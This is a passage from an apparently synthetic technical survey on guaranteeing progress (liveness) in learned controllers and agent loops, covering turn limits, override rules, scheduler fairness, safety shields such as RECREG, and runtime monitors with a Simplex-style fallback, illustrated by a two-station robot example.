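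The limit also has to cover the whole loop. Hou and colleagues give the example of an agent with a turn limit inside an evaluation loop that has none. Each call to the agent ends, but the evaluation can call it forever. If both loops have limits, the limits multiply, so ten rounds of ten turns allow 100 turns. Hou and colleagues advise developers to limit turns, retries, running time and the size of the stored text rather than rely on the model to stop. They also want agent frameworks to apply default limits to the entire loop.

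Wei proposes replacing the open-ended loop with a fixed plan that contains no cycles. If a step fails, the program may retry it, then repair the plan locally, and only then make a new plan. Wei proves that execution terminates under explicit fairness assumptions, but reports no experiments. As with a step limit, execution can terminate without the task succeeding.

A traffic light or an operating system should never stop, so the limit has to apply to each request separately. The requirement then becomes "answer or abandon every request within k steps", which is a safety property. If an abandoned request goes back to the end of the queue, it can still wait forever.

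### Rules that force another action

An override rule can make the system do something else instead of stopping it. Katz writes such rules in scenario-based modelling, in which several small programs run side by side and each can request or block events. The neural network is one of these programs and requests all its possible actions. If another program blocks the highest-scoring action, the system takes the highest-scoring one that remains.

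For liveness, Katz proposes two kinds of rules. If the network chooses an action n times in a row, the first kind blocks that action once. The second blocks the action with a small probability at each step, so a block eventually occurs with probability 1. Both guarantee that the system sometimes takes a different action, but not that this action helps.

The two-station robot shows the difference. One policy only moves back and forth. The other always serves at A and, if a rule forces it to go to B, returns immediately. The table shows how often the robot serves B if the rules apply to both its actions, serving and moving.

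| Rule | Policy that only moves | Policy that serves only A |
|---|---|---|
| Block after 2 identical actions | never | never |
| Block after 3 identical actions | every 8 steps | never |
| Block with probability 0.01 at each step | every 200 steps on average | every 10,000 steps on average |

With n = 2, the moving robot is always at A when the rule forces it to serve, so the rule replaces livelock with starvation. Any even n fails in the same way. With n = 3, the rule forces the robot to serve at B and A in turn, and the requirement holds. No counting rule with n of at least 2 fixes the policy that serves only A, because the robot leaves B after a single step.

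The random rule works for both policies because every sequence of actions eventually occurs by chance, and the same holds in any finite environment where progress always remains possible. But the policy that serves only A needs two forced actions in a row, one to reach B and one to serve there, so its average wait is 1/0.01², or 10,000 steps. Where mistakes are irreversible, random actions will eventually cause one.

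Loops can also be difficult to detect. Katz's rule for Custard counts ten identical rounds, but on a real network small changes in the measured delays would keep resetting the count, so a practical rule needs to tolerate small differences. Conversely, the coin-tossing robot often repeats an action when it is not in a loop.

### Overdue jobs in a scheduler

Katz also mentions resource allocation, where fairness may require that every waiting job eventually runs. Counting repeated actions is not enough to guarantee this. Suppose a learned scheduler prefers short jobs, and new ones keep arriving. If a rule blocks the preferred job, the job with the next-highest score is probably also short, so a long job can wait forever.

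The rule therefore has to record how long each job has waited. Once a job exceeds the limit, the rule can block every other job until the overdue one starts. It must still allow the scheduler to wait, because the overdue job may need more memory than is free. Without the rule, short jobs could keep taking memory as soon as it became free, so the long job would never get enough.

If two jobs are overdue at the same time, two such rules each block the other's job. The scheduler can then only wait, even when both jobs would fit, and if it isn't allowed to wait either, the system deadlocks. In a similar example from Katz, one rule requires a certain action for certain inputs and another blocks that action after three repetitions, which together leave the network with no allowed action. He recommends using a solver to check for deadlocks after adding each rule. Running overdue jobs in a fixed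 order, such as longest wait first, also resolves the scheduler's conflict.

### Shields and lost progress

A shield checks each action that a policy proposes and replaces it if it is too dangerous. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) train a task policy to collect rewards and a backup policy to minimise the probability of ever violating a safety property. At each step t, the shield estimates the risk of taking the proposed action and following the backup policy afterwards. If this risk is below a limit ε_t, the robot takes the action. Otherwise, the backup policy chooses. If the limits add up to at most ε and the risk estimates are correct, the probability of a violation over the whole run is at most ε for any task policy.

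The backup policy does not pursue the task, so the robot can get stuck if the shield keeps intervening. This can happen when the shield wrongly allows a dangerous but rewarding action early in training. The task policy learns a high value for that action and may keep proposing it after the shield starts blocking it. Goodall and Belardinelli solve this by giving every rejected action a value of 0, so that the task policy learns to choose something else. Their proof assumes that rewards are never negative. If each step gave a reward of −1, a value of 0 would make the rejected actions look best.

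A correct shield can also cause starvation. Suppose that every trip between the two stations has a 0.001 risk of a collision, that ε is 0.05, and that the designer uses the limits

ε_t = 6ε / (π²(t + 1)²),

which add up to ε. Only the first five steps have a limit above 0.001. After that, the shield blocks every trip, and the robot stays at one station while the other starves. Goodall and Belardinelli describe a less cautious budget, which subtracts only the immediate risk of each action taken. It would allow about 50 trips. No budget can allow infinitely many, because with this risk a robot that never stops travelling has a collision with probability 1. The safety bound and the liveness requirement therefore contradict each other, and the designer has to give up one of them or find a safer route.

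Other shields block more than safety requires. Goodall and Belardinelli criticise an earlier method, Recovery RL, for measuring risk under the combined behaviour of the task policy and the shield. A step towards a ledge may then count as dangerous if the task policy is likely to continue, even when the backup policy would turn back before the edge. RECREG measures risk under the backup policy alone, so it allows that step.

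If the requirement has a deadline, a safety shield can force progress. Goodall and Belardinelli tested this in the video game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers. The submarine had to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver, a rule that an automaton with 31 states can track. Their method, RECREG, scored higher than the methods they compared it with and had a low violation rate.

For the two stations, a shield could require that the robot serve B at least once in every 100 steps. After serving B, a robot that favours A could use one step to travel and 97 to serve A. The shield would then make it return and serve B at step 100. This leaves no time to retry, so if an attempt to serve B fails half the time, the shield has to intervene earlier. Reserving time for 20 attempts reduces the risk of missing any given deadline to about one in a million, though the robot would still miss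 one eventually.

### Scoring progress while the system runs

No finite log can confirm or refute GF b, so a monitor watching a running system can never determine whether it holds. In *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games*, Krishna, Mallik and Suman (2026) built a monitor that gives a score between 0 and 1 instead. The score starts at 1 and returns to 1 whenever b occurs. At every other step, the monitor multiplies the score by 1 − α. Each occurrence of b also multiplies α by a constant λ below 1, so the score falls more slowly the more often b has occurred.

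If b occurs only finitely often, α eventually stops changing and the score falls to 0. If b occurs infinitely often and the waits never exceed some fixed bound, α shrinks towards 0 and the score converges to 1. The monitor does not need this bound as an input. Krishna and colleagues also extend the proof to waits that grow more slowly than exponentially.

The monitor's patience delays its warning if service stops. With α = 0.1 at the start and λ = 0.9, the score takes longer and longer to fall to 1/2:

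| Services of B so far | Fall in score per step | Steps until the score is 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 7 |
| 10 | 3.5% | 20 |
| 50 | 0.05% | about 1,340 |
| 100 | 0.0003% | about 261,000 |

For the robot whose waits at B keep doubling, α shrinks by only 10% per service, so the score drops almost to 0 before each service and then jumps back to 1. If λ were below 1/2, α would shrink faster than the waits grow, and the score would converge to 1.

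Krishna and colleagues use the monitors to watch a robot's surroundings. In their example, a vacuum-cleaning robot has to visit every room infinitely often, provided that every door opens infinitely often. The robot can satisfy this formula by standing next to a door forever so that the door never opens. They therefore allow only strategies under which the doors can still open. Before the robot starts, they use a known model, rather than learning, to compute one strategy for every possible set of working doors. While it runs, one monitor per door estimates whether that door keeps opening, and the robot chooses a strategy at random, with probabilities that depend on the monitors' scores. If the set of doors that keep opening doesn't depend on the robot's behaviour and their waits are bounded, the choice almost surely settles on the right strategy. In the tests, this took at most a few hundred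 steps.

A designer could also use the monitor to watch a learned policy. Whenever the score for B falls below 1/2, a simple, trusted controller would take over, serve B, and return control to the network. If the network stops serving B, the score falls towards 0 and must cross 1/2, so GF b holds whatever the network does, provided that the controller can always reach B. Engineers call this pairing of an unverified controller with a trusted one a Simplex architecture.

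This guarantee still allows ever longer waits, because after each service the monitor waits longer before intervening. A timer that calls the trusted controller after 100 steps without service also ensures GF b, and it keeps the waits short. But someone has to know that 100 steps is a reasonable limit, whereas the monitor needs no such number.

Both arrangements fail if the network first takes the robot somewhere from which B is unreachable. Staying where B is reachable is a safety property, so a shield can enforce it by blocking any action that might make B unreachable. But the shield has to know which transitions are possible, and training in an unknown environment may not reveal them all.
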